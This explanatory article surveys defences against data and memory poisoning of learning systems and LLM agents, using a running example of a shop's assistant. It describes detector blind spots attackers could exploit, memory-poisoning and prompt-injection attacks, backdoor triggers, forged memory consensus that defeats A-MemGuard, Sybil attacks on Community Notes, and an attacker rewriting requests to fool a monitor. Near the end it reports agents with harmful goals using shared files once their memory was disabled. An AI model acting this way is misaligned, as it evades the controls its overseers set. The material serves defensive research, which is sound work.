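A drift detector is a statistical test that signals when incoming data or a model's error rate no longer matches what was seen in a reference period. Some detectors track errors, so people have to label responses as right or wrong. Others compare only the inputs and need no labels.

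The **Drift Detection Method** (DDM), which Gama and colleagues published in 2004, tracks errors. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the share of the first i labelled requests that the model got wrong. The standard error of this share, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

s<sub>i</sub> = √(p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>) / i)

DDM stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p<sub>min</sub> and s<sub>min</sub>. It then applies two thresholds:

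- warning: p<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub> ≥ p<sub>min</sub> + 2s<sub>min</sub>
- alarm: p<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub> ≥ p<sub>min</sub> + 3s<sub>min</sub>

Suppose the shop's assistant got 500 of its first 10,000 requests wrong. Then p<sub>min</sub> is 5% and s<sub>min</sub> is 0.22 percentage points, which puts the warning at 5.44% and the alarm at 5.65%. After a bad retraining, the assistant's error rate jumps to 8%. DDM averages over all requests since it started, so its running error rate rises slowly. On average, the warning comes after about 800 more requests and the alarm after about 1,740. By the time of the alarm, the assistant has made about 52 more mistakes than it would have at the old rate.

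The system's response to detected drift can help an attacker. Korycki and Krawczyk explain that a warning usually makes the system start storing recent examples, and an alarm makes it replace the old model with one trained on them. This makes sense if the world has changed, but if an attacker caused the alarm, the new model learns from examples collected during the attack.

**Adaptive windowing** (ADWIN) keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold ε, it discards the older part. The window therefore grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change. In the version its designers recommend for practical use,

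ε = √((2/m) · σ² · ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m)) · ln(2/δ′)

Here σ² is the variance of the results, and 1/m is 1/n<sub>0</sub> + 1/n<sub>1</sub>, where n<sub>0</sub> and n<sub>1</sub> are the sizes of the two parts. δ′ is the accepted risk of a false alarm divided by the size of the whole window. Dividing makes the threshold stricter, because testing many splits makes a false alarm more likely. With 10,000 requests split in half, a 5% error rate and an accepted risk of 0.002, the error rates of the two halves must differ by about 2.9 percentage points to trigger an alarm.

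The **population stability index** (PSI) needs no labels. It sorts inputs into categories and compares each category's share in the reference data, p<sub>k</sub>, with its share now, q<sub>k</sub>:

PSI = Σ (q<sub>k</sub> − p<sub>k</sub>) · ln(q<sub>k</sub> / p<sub>k</sub>)

Under a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means the data is stable and a PSI above 0.25 means it has shifted a lot. When the courier strike doubled the share of late-parcel messages from 20% to 40%, the PSI would have been about 0.20. When the shop changed its refund policy, the messages stayed the same, so the PSI would have been zero despite the concept drift.

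**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) compares whole examples instead of preset categories. It uses a function k that is high when two examples are similar:

MMD² = (average k within the reference data) + (average k within the new data) − 2 · (average k between the two)

If both sets come from the same distribution, the result should be close to zero. A permutation test checks whether a higher value could be due to chance. It mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times and counts how often a split gives a value at least as high.

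Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, point out that tests of one feature at a time miss changes in how features occur together. Suppose half of the shop's messages concern late parcels and half come from new customers, with no connection between the two. If an attack makes all late-parcel messages come from new customers, both shares can stay at a half. A test of each share would miss this change, but MMD with a suitable k would detect it.

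### Why a rare backdoor disappears in the average

A simpler alarm than DDM's goes off when the error rate over 10,000 labelled requests is three standard errors above a known baseline of 5%. One standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or 0.22 points, so the error rate has to rise by about 0.65 points to trigger it. If a backdoor affects 0.1% of requests and the model gets all of them wrong, the backdoor adds at most 0.1 points.

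More data would help only slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of requests. The shop would need about 430,000 labelled requests for a rise of 0.1 points to equal three standard errors, and even then the alarm would go off only about half the time. With 500 labelled requests a month, it could detect only rises of about 2.9 points or more.

This calculation also assumes that the labelled data includes requests with the trigger. An attacker may wait months after planting the backdoor before using the trigger, and until then the backdoor adds no errors.

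Monitoring smaller groups of requests can help. If the ten affected requests (0.1% of 10,000) all concern one product that accounts for 100 requests, the expected number of errors for that product rises from 5 to about 14.5, a rise of more than four standard errors. But the shop doesn't know which group to watch. If it watched 1,000 groups with a three-standard-error alarm, chance alone would typically cause at least one false alarm per round.

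### Comparing with data the attacker can't change

The choice of reference data matters as much as the choice of test. In the earlier seven-month attack on the shop, each version passed because the shop compared it with the previous month's version, which had already learned from poisoned data.

Hinder and colleagues worked out which changes a detector can never find by comparing two windows of data. With unlimited data, it misses a change if and only if the two windows have the same average distribution in every comparison it makes. The table applies this result to three common choices of reference.

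| Reference data | Changes the detector misses | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The previous window, of the same length | Patterns that repeat with the length of the window | A weekly comparison misses false claims that have arrived every Monday since before monitoring began |
| A fixed early period | Repeating patterns whose average matches the early period | False refusals on Mondays cancel out false refunds on Tuesdays |
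| All data so far | Changes during the start-up period, if later data stay at its average | A burst of false claims during start-up gives way to a steady flow at the same average rate |

Hinder and colleagues built artificial streams of 1,000 examples to fit these blind spots and tested them with MMD. The detector that compared neighbouring windows of 100 examples missed a repeating pattern, as did the one with a fixed reference of 100, but lengthening the fixed reference to 150 exposed it. Detectors with fixed or growing references missed changes confined to the start-up period, while the one with neighbouring windows caught them. Combining detectors with different windows therefore helps, because a change goes undetected only if it fits the blind spots of all of them. An attacker would also need to know or guess the window lengths, and Hinder and colleagues say such attacks might be numerically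 unstable.

A blind spot can be useful when it hides harmless variation. On pressure data from a water network, one-day windows flagged weekends, while one-week windows mostly flagged a leak. The shop might choose weekly windows to avoid an alarm every Saturday, but it would then be less likely to notice an attack that repeats weekly.

In this theory, a growing reference misses the least. But the theory assumes unlimited data, so any difference, however small, triggers an alarm. A real detector has a threshold, and a slow attack can stay below it while poisoned data accumulates in the reference.

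A trusted reference set avoids this problem, because the company keeps its checked examples out of the learning loop and tests each new version against them. Suppose the shop keeps 500 late-parcel cases, of which 350 deserve a refund. After the first month of the attack, the assistant wrongly refuses about 10 of those refunds, which might be normal variation between versions. By the seventh month, it wrongly refuses about 70. When the shop changes its policy, staff relabel the affected cases, so the set stays current without taking in any customer's data.

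The set takes staff time to maintain, and it can reveal problems only with the kinds of cases it contains. If the shop picks 500 requests at random, a type that makes up 0.1% of all requests has a 61% chance of being left out. A trigger that honest customers never use won't be in the set. MITRE advises testing for backdoor triggers, but the tester has to guess what the trigger might be.

The shop should also keep the set secret, since an attacker who knew the cases could leave the assistant's behaviour on them unchanged.

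### Detectors designed with an attacker in mind

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* offers some evidence that secrecy helps, though its attacker changes the inputs to a trained classifier and doesn't poison the training data. In the simulations, the attacker probes the classifier, trains separate models on its outputs, and discards any attack on which those models disagree.

MD3 is a detector that needs no labels because it counts the inputs that the classifier is unsure about. It missed the attack on all four datasets because the attacker had kept only inputs that the classifier was likely to be confident about. Tracking accuracy with full labels caught the attack every time.

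The paper's own method, Predict-Detect, divides the input features between a model that answers users and one that stays hidden. The attacker can only learn to fool the visible model, so an attack makes the two start to disagree. This method also caught all four attacks, and it needed labels for only 2.5% to 5% of the data. Accuracy over the whole stream was between 85% and 97%, compared with 69% to 74% when nobody responded to the attack. The simulated attacker did not try to learn about the hidden model, so a better-informed one might do more damage.

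Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two forms of poisoning. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker scatters individual false examples through the data. These rarely cause a false alarm, but they can slow a model's adaptation to a real change. In concept-based poisoning, the false examples form a consistent pattern, such as 250 cases that all suggest the shop has stopped refunding late parcels. Such a pattern can trigger a false alarm or cancel out a real change. Filters that look for odd examples tend to miss it because the false examples are consistent with one another.

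The detector is a neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data. If it starts to reconstruct new data differently, the data may have drifted. Two additions make the detector harder to poison. One limits how much unusual examples can affect its training, and the other switches off inputs that look corrupted.

The researchers compared the new detector with five existing ones on 12 data streams, half artificial and half real. Each detector decided when to update the same type of classifier. For instance-based poisoning, they gave 5% to 25% of examples a random wrong label. For concept-based poisoning, they inserted 10 to 100 artificial patterns of 250 examples each. With the existing detectors, heavy mislabelling often brought the classifier's accuracy close to random guessing, and inserted patterns eventually pushed it below that. The new detector came first on every stream in both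 tests, and even 25% false labels caused no sharp drop in accuracy.

When the researchers removed one addition at a time, they found that limiting unusual examples helped most against scattered errors, and switching off corrupted inputs helped most against consistent patterns.

The rankings are easier to trust than the paper's robustness scores. The formula for the score measures loss of performance, so lower should be better, but the results treat higher scores as better. Another limitation is that the simulated poison was random or machine-generated and wasn't designed to beat the new detector.

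Korycki and Krawczyk's method also assumes that a real change becomes more common over time, while poison arrives periodically and makes up a small share of the data. But a patient attacker can increase the poison steadily too. The detector is therefore good at resisting certain kinds of false data, but it can't distinguish a gradual real change from gradual poisoning.

### Scanning text before an agent saves it

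An attack on an agent may be a single sentence, which hardly changes any average. An alternative is to scan the text the agent reads. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on the attacks in MPBench. In the table, "explicit" attacks are commands, commands that take effect only when the user agrees, and repeated claims. "Plausible" attacks are false facts, false records of past success, and harmful steps for a procedure.

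| Detector | All attacks detected | Harmless text flagged | Explicit attacks detected | Plausible attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |

PromptArmor, which uses a language model with 70 billion parameters, did best by far, but it missed more than half of the plausible attacks. DataFilter flagged harmless text more often than attacks.

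Even a 1% false alarm rate can be a burden when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 documents and 100 of them are poisoned. A detector with PromptArmor's error rates would catch about 68 of the poisoned documents and miss the other 32. It would also flag about 1,000 harmless documents, so only one alarm in 16 would be real.

Dash and colleagues then retrained or adapted three of the detectors for memory poisoning. PIGuard's detection rate rose to 47.67%, but its false alarm rate rose to 5.33%. PromptArmor got slightly worse on both measures. The researchers conclude that adaptation brought no meaningful improvement in detection and that the weakness is structural. That conclusion may be too strong, since CommandSans's detection rate rose to 61% after retraining and its false alarm rate fell from 45% to 8.67%.

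Their explanation for the misses on plausible attacks is still convincing. A dangerous sentence from an attacker about where to file damage claims may have the same wording as a harmless one from the courier. They therefore recommend checking each entry as it is written, against rules about what the agent may store and which addresses it may contact, and monitoring the memory afterwards, but they didn't test either measure.

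### When poisoned memory looks like a faulty model

If a false entry gets past these checks, the company may first learn of it when the agent misbehaves, and may then blame the wrong part of the system. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, studied this with three agents that write financial or medical reports and share a document store. An attacker uploads one document that reads like a company policy and leads the agents to include customer or patient identifiers, which data protection rules prohibit in such reports. If the company blames the model and retrains it, the document stays in the store and the violations return.

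The researchers tested three existing methods for finding the cause of an agent's mistake on 64 such failures. The first method attributed all 64 to the model. The second attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory. The third labelled every case "memory ambiguous". The paper's abstract says that "the attribution system" attributed every failure to the model, which is true only of the first method. Ahad and colleagues argue that a company would retrain its model after an ambiguous result too, although a result that mentions memory might equally prompt someone to check the memory.

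They also offer a proof that audits of the model alone can't settle the question, because a faulty model with a clean memory could produce exactly the same behaviour. But a company can also record the agent's written reasoning. In 59 of the 65 cases where the attack worked and the specialised classifiers missed it, the agent cited the planted document as its authority in that reasoning. An investigator who read it would know which document to check, and would then have to find out whether the company had ever issued such a policy. This evidence comes from one model, gpt-oss-20b, whose reasoning the researchers could read.

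Four safety classifiers examined the document, the retrieved text and the final reports. Two, including one trained specifically on memory poisoning, flagged none of the 70 test documents at any stage. The other two flagged 20% and 30% of the final reports, which contradicts the abstract's claim that all four detected nothing. Each of the four flagged all ten entries modelled on the earlier attacks MINJA and AgentPoison. As in MPBench, the classifiers did much better on overt attacks.

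Nobody has shown that real companies are stuck in this cycle of retraining. Ahad and colleagues cite Microsoft's finding about 31 companies as evidence, but those companies were the ones planting the memories.

### Testing behaviour and auditing memory

A behavioural probe is a test request that a company sends to its own system on a schedule to see whether the response has changed. Shao and colleagues probed their customer service agent after every ten rounds, which is how they noticed its sudden loss of safety.

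A small set of probes can miss poisoning. Yang and colleagues found that poison affected about 5% of later tasks in some memory systems. At that rate, ten randomly chosen probes have only a 40% chance of revealing it, and it takes 59 to reach a 95% chance. Fewer should be enough if they test likely targets, such as payment details. The company should run the probes on a copy of the agent to keep the test conversations out of its real memory.

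Detection also depends on how the company judges the responses. Ahad and colleagues checked their agents' reports for forbidden identifiers in two ways. A text search found them in about 19% of outputs, while a check that included a language model judge found them in about 88%. The researchers say many reports conveyed the forbidden information without using the exact term. Some of the judge's findings may have been wrong, but a company relying on the text search would probably have missed most of the violations.

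Ahad and colleagues also tested two ways of auditing the memory itself. The first monitors how widely the system retrieves each entry. The system's three agents search the memory with different questions, and a planted policy can affect the whole report only if all three retrieve it. The monitor separated the planted documents perfectly from the harmless ones. When the researchers rewrote the planted documents in 25 ways to evade it, no version both escaped the monitor and kept its full effect.

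This perfect result needs independent confirmation. Every harmless document scored zero, meaning none came up for more than one question. In a real company, a genuine policy on customer privacy might come up for every question and set off a false alarm. The reported scores for planted documents ranged from 1.48 to 1.54, but the published formula can't exceed 1.5 when there are three questions. The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker could plant several narrow documents, each aimed at one agent.

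The second audit starts after somebody has confirmed a violation. It removes one entry from memory, starting with the one the agents retrieve most often, then runs the agents again and checks whether the violation is still there. If it is, the audit puts the entry back and tries the next most retrieved one. Each check takes a majority vote over several runs because an agent's responses vary.

This removal test found the planted document in 21 of the 24 attack scenarios where the violation could be reproduced. It flagged no document in 14 scenarios without an attack, though with so few trials the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 19%. A forensic tool that judges documents by their content found none of the planted ones. In the three scenarios where the removal test failed, the model kept including patient identifiers after the planted document was removed. Ahad and colleagues attribute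 this to medical vocabulary that had built up in the agents' stored reports.

Removing one entry at a time also fails when either of two entries can cause the same mistake on its own. In the shop example, these could be the false note about returns and the record of the refund it caused. If the shop removes only one, the other can still cause the next wrong refund. The shop would have to try removing pairs of entries, and a memory of 50 entries has 1,225 pairs.

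## Does drawing feedback from more varied sources limit the damage?

A company doesn't have to find all the poisoned data if no single source has enough influence to do much harm. Feedback diversity means drawing new data, ratings and corrections from many independent sources and limiting the weight of any one of them. The term covers several methods that researchers developed separately for image classifiers, recommenders, social media and agent memory.

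Suppose the shop averages scores from n equally weighted sources, and an attacker controls m of them. If he can change each score by at most B, he can move the average by at most mB/n. Adding sources lowers this limit only if he doesn't control the new ones too.

The honest sources also need to make different mistakes. If the error of each source has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

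σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Averaging ratings from 100 uncorrelated raters reduces the variance to 1% of σ², the variance of a single rating. If the correlation between raters is 0.2, the variance falls only to 20.8% of σ², about what five independent raters would give. Extra ratings therefore add little when raters share a bias, as ChatGPT's users seem to have shared a bias toward flattery.

### Capping each account

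The simplest method is to limit how many ratings count from each account. Suppose 150 customers give the shop two ratings each in a month, and an attacker adds 100 from one account, which is a quarter of the 400 ratings. If the shop counts at most three per account, he supplies 3 of 303, or about 1%, and he would need 34 accounts to get all 100 counted.

A cap therefore protects a system less when accounts are cheap. On Community Notes, volunteers on the social network X write and rate corrections to misleading posts. Each account needs a verified phone number and gets one vote per note. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an account costs about $3 a month and a vote about 5 cents. The shop could make accounts more expensive by accepting only one rating per paid order.

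### Medians and trimmed means

The Antidote network detector resisted poisoning by using medians, and the same idea works for ratings. Suppose eight honest reviewers score a draft reply 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6 out of 10, and an attacker adds two scores of 10. The average rises from 4.75 to 5.8, while the median stays at 5. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. Dropping two scores from each end here gives 5.2.

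The median stays within the range of the honest scores until half of all scores are false. Eight false scores of 10 would raise it to 8.

The 2025 paper *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies medians to training on people's comparisons of replies. Its algorithm estimates how much each labeller values each feature of a reply, then takes the median for each feature across labellers. Under the proof's assumptions, the result depends mainly on whether that median is positive or negative, so a labeller who already likes a feature gains little by exaggerating how much they like it. A company can't use this theoretical guarantee to work out how many false ratings its chatbot could withstand.

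*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) is less favourable to medians. It assumes that labellers want the system to adopt their own answer, so they try to guess the median and all end up reporting the same value, which may not be what any of them believes. The total error can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if one labeller is right every time. Whether labellers report honestly under a median therefore depends on what they want.

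### Fifty models and a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a much stronger guarantee. The method divides the training examples into k groups, trains a separate model on each group, and has the models vote on every new input. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group using only that example's content, so an attacker who adds or deletes one example can't change where the others go and can affect only one model.

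Suppose 50 models classify a photograph, 34 of them vote "dog", 12 vote "cat" and four vote for other animals. The best an attacker can do with one poisoned example is to turn one "dog" vote into a "cat" vote, which narrows the gap of 22 votes by two. Eleven such examples produce a tie at 23 votes each. If the tie rule favours "dog", the answer survives, so changing it takes more than 11 poisoned examples. If the rule favours "cat", it takes more than 10. In general, the number of additions or deletions that the answer is guaranteed to survive is

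⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering an existing example counts as one deletion and one addition, so the guarantee here covers only five alterations.

The proof holds whatever form the poisoned data takes. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data.

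Accuracy falls because each model learns from only a small part of the data. The table gives results for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a harder set with 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. The last column gives the largest attack under which at least half of the test images are guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | What the attacker can change | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
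|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Any examples | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | Any examples | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Any examples | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Any examples | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Any examples | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 50 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 1,000 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |

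On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 1,000 cut accuracy from 70% to 45%. With fewer than half of the images classified correctly, the typical image had no guarantee. The last two rows use a variant that defends against attackers who can change only the labels. Each model can then learn from all the photographs without their labels, which keeps accuracy high. This variant also uses a different training method, so its results aren't directly comparable with the other rows. A company whose raters can vote but can't write the examples is closer to this easier case.

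*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each training example in several models. Further gains may be limited. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, this method and the one it improves are within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use the most data-efficient learner.

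This method is poorly suited to large language models. The winning answer would need a lead of at least 500 votes, and so at least 500 models, to be guaranteed against the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. If a developer split 260 billion tokens among 500 models, each would get 520 million, enough for 26 million parameters by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The model that Souly and colleagues trained on the whole set had 13 billion. The developer would also have to run all 500 models for every request, and it isn't obvious how to count their votes, because free-text replies rarely match word for word.

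The shop could still use the method for a narrow decision, such as whether to grant a refund, by training 50 small classifiers on past cases. But the guarantee's limit applies to the total number of false cases in the data. An attacker who adds two a month would exceed a limit of 11 in the sixth month, and the guarantee would no longer hold from then on.

### Learning about what the system wouldn't have shown

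In the policing and recommender loops, a system that acted only on its own predictions stopped collecting data that could correct them. Random exploration reserves a small share of recommendations for items the system would not otherwise show.

Suppose a video site makes 100,000 recommendations a day and picks 2% of them at random from 1,000 videos. Each video gets about two random showings a day, however low its score. If an attacker lowers a good video's score with false bad ratings, the video still gets about 100 random showings in 50 days, and honest viewers who see it can counter the false ratings with their own.

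Exploration means showing people some things they may not like, but this can do little harm or even help. *PIE* (2023) describes a test on a large video recommender that separated the effect of showing unfamiliar content from the effect of learning from the responses. Showing unfamiliar content increased users' strong connections with video creators by 0.55%, even without that learning. The test supports exploration as a product feature, but it didn't involve an attacker, so it doesn't measure resistance to poisoning.

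Exploration by itself doesn't reduce the weight of false ratings. But if a site counted only ratings of randomly shown videos, an attacker could no longer choose which videos to rate. With 1% of equally active accounts, he would supply about 1% of the ratings of any video.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

A large group can outvote everyone else even if each member has one vote. Community Notes therefore publishes a note only if people with different viewpoints rate it as helpful. Its core algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as

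rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> · f<sub>n</sub>

Here μ is the average level of ratings and i<sub>u</sub> is how generously this user rates. The user's viewpoint f<sub>u</sub> and the note's slant f<sub>n</sub> are positions on a single scale, which usually corresponds to politics. The remaining term, i<sub>n</sub>, is the approval that neither generosity nor a shared viewpoint can explain. A note typically needs an i<sub>n</sub> above 0.40 to appear.

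Estimating i<sub>n</sub> is like drawing a straight line through a graph of ratings against viewpoints and reading its height in the middle. Suppose users at +0.5 all rate a note 1, while users at −0.5 rate it 0.2 on average. The line is at 0.6 in the middle. If μ and i<sub>u</sub> together account for 0.3, then i<sub>n</sub> is 0.3 and the note stays hidden. This would be true even if nine in ten raters were at +0.5 and the average rating was 0.92. A note that both sides rated 0.9 would score 0.6 and appear. (The real algorithm also pulls its estimates towards zero, which this example ignores.)

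This protection can also keep helpful notes from being published. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes. Even with only honest raters, it left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished under every condition they tried. In a smaller simulation where everybody rated every note, it left only 1.3% unpublished, so a shortage of ratings may explain much of the loss.

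Hostile raters made this worse. When about 12% of raters consistently voted down helpful notes, none of those notes appeared. The algorithm filters out raters who often disagree with the outcome, but at that share the hostile raters were numerous enough to change the outcome, so the filter stopped catching them.

The exact percentages depend on how the researchers simulated the raters. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that X itself published 8.3% of submitted notes, after an average delay of 26 hours. Many of the unpublished notes may not have deserved publication.

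An agreement rule also can't remove a bias that all groups share. If left-wing and right-wing users of a chatbot both prefer flattering replies, those replies will pass.

### Comparing memories before trusting one

An agent can apply the same idea to its own notes. In *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the agent retrieves several related memories and works out separately what each would lead it to do. It ignores any memory that leads to very different reasoning from the rest. It also stores the rejected reasoning as a "lesson" and checks later plans against these lessons, which is meant to stop a mistake from becoming a precedent.

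The researchers tested this against AgentPoison on an agent that answers questions about health records. The table gives results for two models and two retrieval methods, DPR and REALM, with the figure for the undefended agent first.

| Model and retrieval method | Attack success at retrieval | Attack success on the whole task | Accuracy on normal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 83.0% → 71.3% |
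| Llama 8B, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 62.5% → 63.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 12.8% | 76.6% → 75.1% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100% → 0% | 100% → 6.4% | 48.9% → 39.2% |

Wei and colleagues say that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95%. That matches their retrieval results, but on the whole task the attack still worked in 6% to 36% of cases. Accuracy on normal tasks fell by about ten points or more in two of the four settings, although on a separate question-answering task it rose in three of four. A-MemGuard cut the success rate of an attack like MINJA, which uses only ordinary queries, from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama.

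More memories made the comparison more reliable. In one setting, attacks succeeded on the whole task 42% of the time when the agent compared two memories, 36% with four and 4% with eight. But each extra memory adds processing before the model answers, and an agent with only one memory on a subject has nothing to compare it with.

### When one attacker supplies all the variety

These methods count accounts, votes or memories, but limiting the damage depends on how many independent people are behind them. One person can pretend to be many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

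Selvam and colleagues show how an attacker could fake agreement on Community Notes. The algorithm infers a user's viewpoint from past ratings, so an attacker can give each account a viewpoint by choosing how it votes. In a simulation, 100 fake accounts each rated 100 existing notes, and their inferred viewpoints covered most of the range of real users. The accounts then rated the target note as helpful, and the algorithm treated their votes as agreement between people with opposing views. An account can sometimes raise a note's score by voting against it. The algorithm fits a line relating users' viewpoints to their ratings of the note, and the note's score depends on the line's height at the middle of the viewpoint range. If supporters cluster on one side, a low rating from further out on that side makes the line steeper and raises it at the middle.

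The researchers calculated what share of notes an attacker could push over the publication threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. Among notes that scored below the median, the share was 7% using the viewpoints that the fake accounts had reached and 10.7% using the full range of real viewpoints. Among all notes below the threshold, it was 27% to 32%, but none of the notes that the algorithm had already scored as clearly unhelpful could be pushed over with so few ratings. Ten accounts and ten votes would cost about $30.50.

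This estimate covers only the core algorithm. X also looks for groups of accounts that vote together and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It requires some "helpful" votes from each side, but the fake accounts are set up to supply those. Once a note is published, more real users rate it, and they may vote it back down.

In X's new defence, the company asks randomly chosen contributors to rate a note, calculates a second score from those ratings, and hides the note if that score differs too much from the normal one. If the company asked a random 1% of users, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost of an attack to roughly $3,000. That figure comes from the researchers' cost model, not from measured attacks on X. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes for xAI, so an independent test would be useful.

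False variety also defeats A-MemGuard, which assumes that most of an agent's memories are clean. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker direct write access to memory. The attacker planted three forged records of safety checks that the agent had supposedly completed, then added ten rounds of records citing the earlier ones. The forged records became the consensus. In the health-records test, the agent skipped its checks in all 50 trials on each of three models, with or without A-MemGuard.

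On question-answering and shopping tasks, the same attack worked about half the time without a defence. With A-MemGuard, it worked in 46% of question-answering trials and 38% of shopping trials. Karamchandani and colleagues suggest that the attack was weaker on these tasks because the agent could also see search results or product listings when it decided. The attacker had not written these, since they came from outside the agent's memory.

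An attacker without write access can make a claim appear to have several sources by repeating it across several documents until the agent includes it in its summary. Dash and colleagues describe this as one of the routes into memory. The shop could count such a claim once per independent origin, but only if it records where each statement came from.

Another approach looks at who wrote the entries. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks leave traces in metadata, the information stored alongside an entry, and that defences miss these traces if they check only the content. Metadata might reveal that ten notes came from one account within a minute, but a patient attacker could spread them out.

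Even real and independent records can mislead an agent if somebody else chooses which ones it keeps. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models and found that changing which genuine experiences an agent retained, or the order in which it processed the same experiences, could lead it to behave badly. If the shop's assistant remembers only four refunds, all authentic but made as special exceptions, the four memories will agree and the assistant may treat the exception as the rule. Pan and colleagues report that the defences they tested gave only partial protection.

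### What correct minorities lose

Medians and trimmed means filter out unusual opinions, whether they come from an attacker or from people with an unusual problem. Suppose 15 of 100 customers use screen readers and report that a reply is unreadable, while the other 85 approve it. The average approval falls by 15 percentage points, but the median rating is still "good", so the complaint has no effect on it. A trimmed mean that drops a fifth of the ratings from each end would also exclude all 15 complaints.

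Developers may recruit varied raters to make a system fairer or to make it harder to poison, but these are different goals. A panel that mirrors the public can represent many groups and still be easy to poison if anyone can join it repeatedly. A small panel of verified employees is harder for outsiders to poison, but its members may all dislike the same kind of reply. Evidence that varied raters make a chatbot more acceptable to different groups therefore doesn't show that it can withstand false ratings.

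The same methods also slow adaptation to real change. Levine and Feizi's guarantee applies to true examples as well as false ones. If the shop's 50 classifiers vote 34 to 12 for last month's policy, with the rest undecided, the first ten correct examples of the new policy can't change the answer. Similarly, an agent with A-MemGuard might reject its first accurate note about the new policy if that note disagrees with several old ones, and might even store it as an error to avoid.

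The shop can avoid this for its own policy changes by having staff relabel old cases and correct old notes directly. It can't for changes that customers notice first, such as a courier no longer delivering to one town. If it waits for reports from ten separate customers before acting, an attacker with nine accounts can't trigger a false alarm, but nine people in that town may lose their parcels before the assistant learns about the problem.

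## How is a poisoned system contained and restored?

Some poisoned data will get past any filter or vote, and the company then has to repair the system while customers are using it. Suppose a customer tells the shop on 24 March that its assistant sent her to a fake damage-claims site. The assistant copied the false address from the courier's tracking page on 3 March and has been giving it to customers since.

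### Stop the writes before deleting anything

The shop should first pause retraining and make the agent's memory read-only. Until it does, each conversation about damaged goods may add another record containing the false address, and the next model may train on those conversations. The shop should also copy the memory, training data and current model before anyone deletes anything, because investigators will need them.

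Switching off the memory tool may not stop the assistant from storing text elsewhere. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which agents with harmful goals passed them to later agents through stored text. When the researchers disabled the agents' memory, some used shared files instead. The shop therefore has to check every place where its assistant can write text and read it later, such as the comments field on an order.

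A read-only memory still contains the false address. The shop could run the assistant without memory until the repair is finished, but then the assistant would forget every customer. Alternatively, a second system could check each action before the agent takes it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*. It keeps its own security notes on the session and can block an action. In their tests, an attack that spreads hidden instructions over several tool results worked 93% to 98% of the time on three undefended models and never worked with the monitor. With the monitor, the agents completed at most 2.7 percentage points fewer of their ordinary tasks.

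However, Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude memory poisoning from the threats they address. In another of their tests, a strong attacking model read the monitor's notes and rewrote its own requests in response, and 25% of attacks succeeded. In the example they analyse, the attacker gave an innocent explanation that nothing in the session could confirm or contradict. A false memory could mislead the monitor in the same way.

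### Find out who wrote the entry

To trace the false address, the shop needs provenance, a record of where an entry came from and who could have written it. A useful record would show that the assistant saved the address on 3 March, during a particular customer's session, from the courier's tracking page. The shop could then search for everything else the assistant saved from that page.

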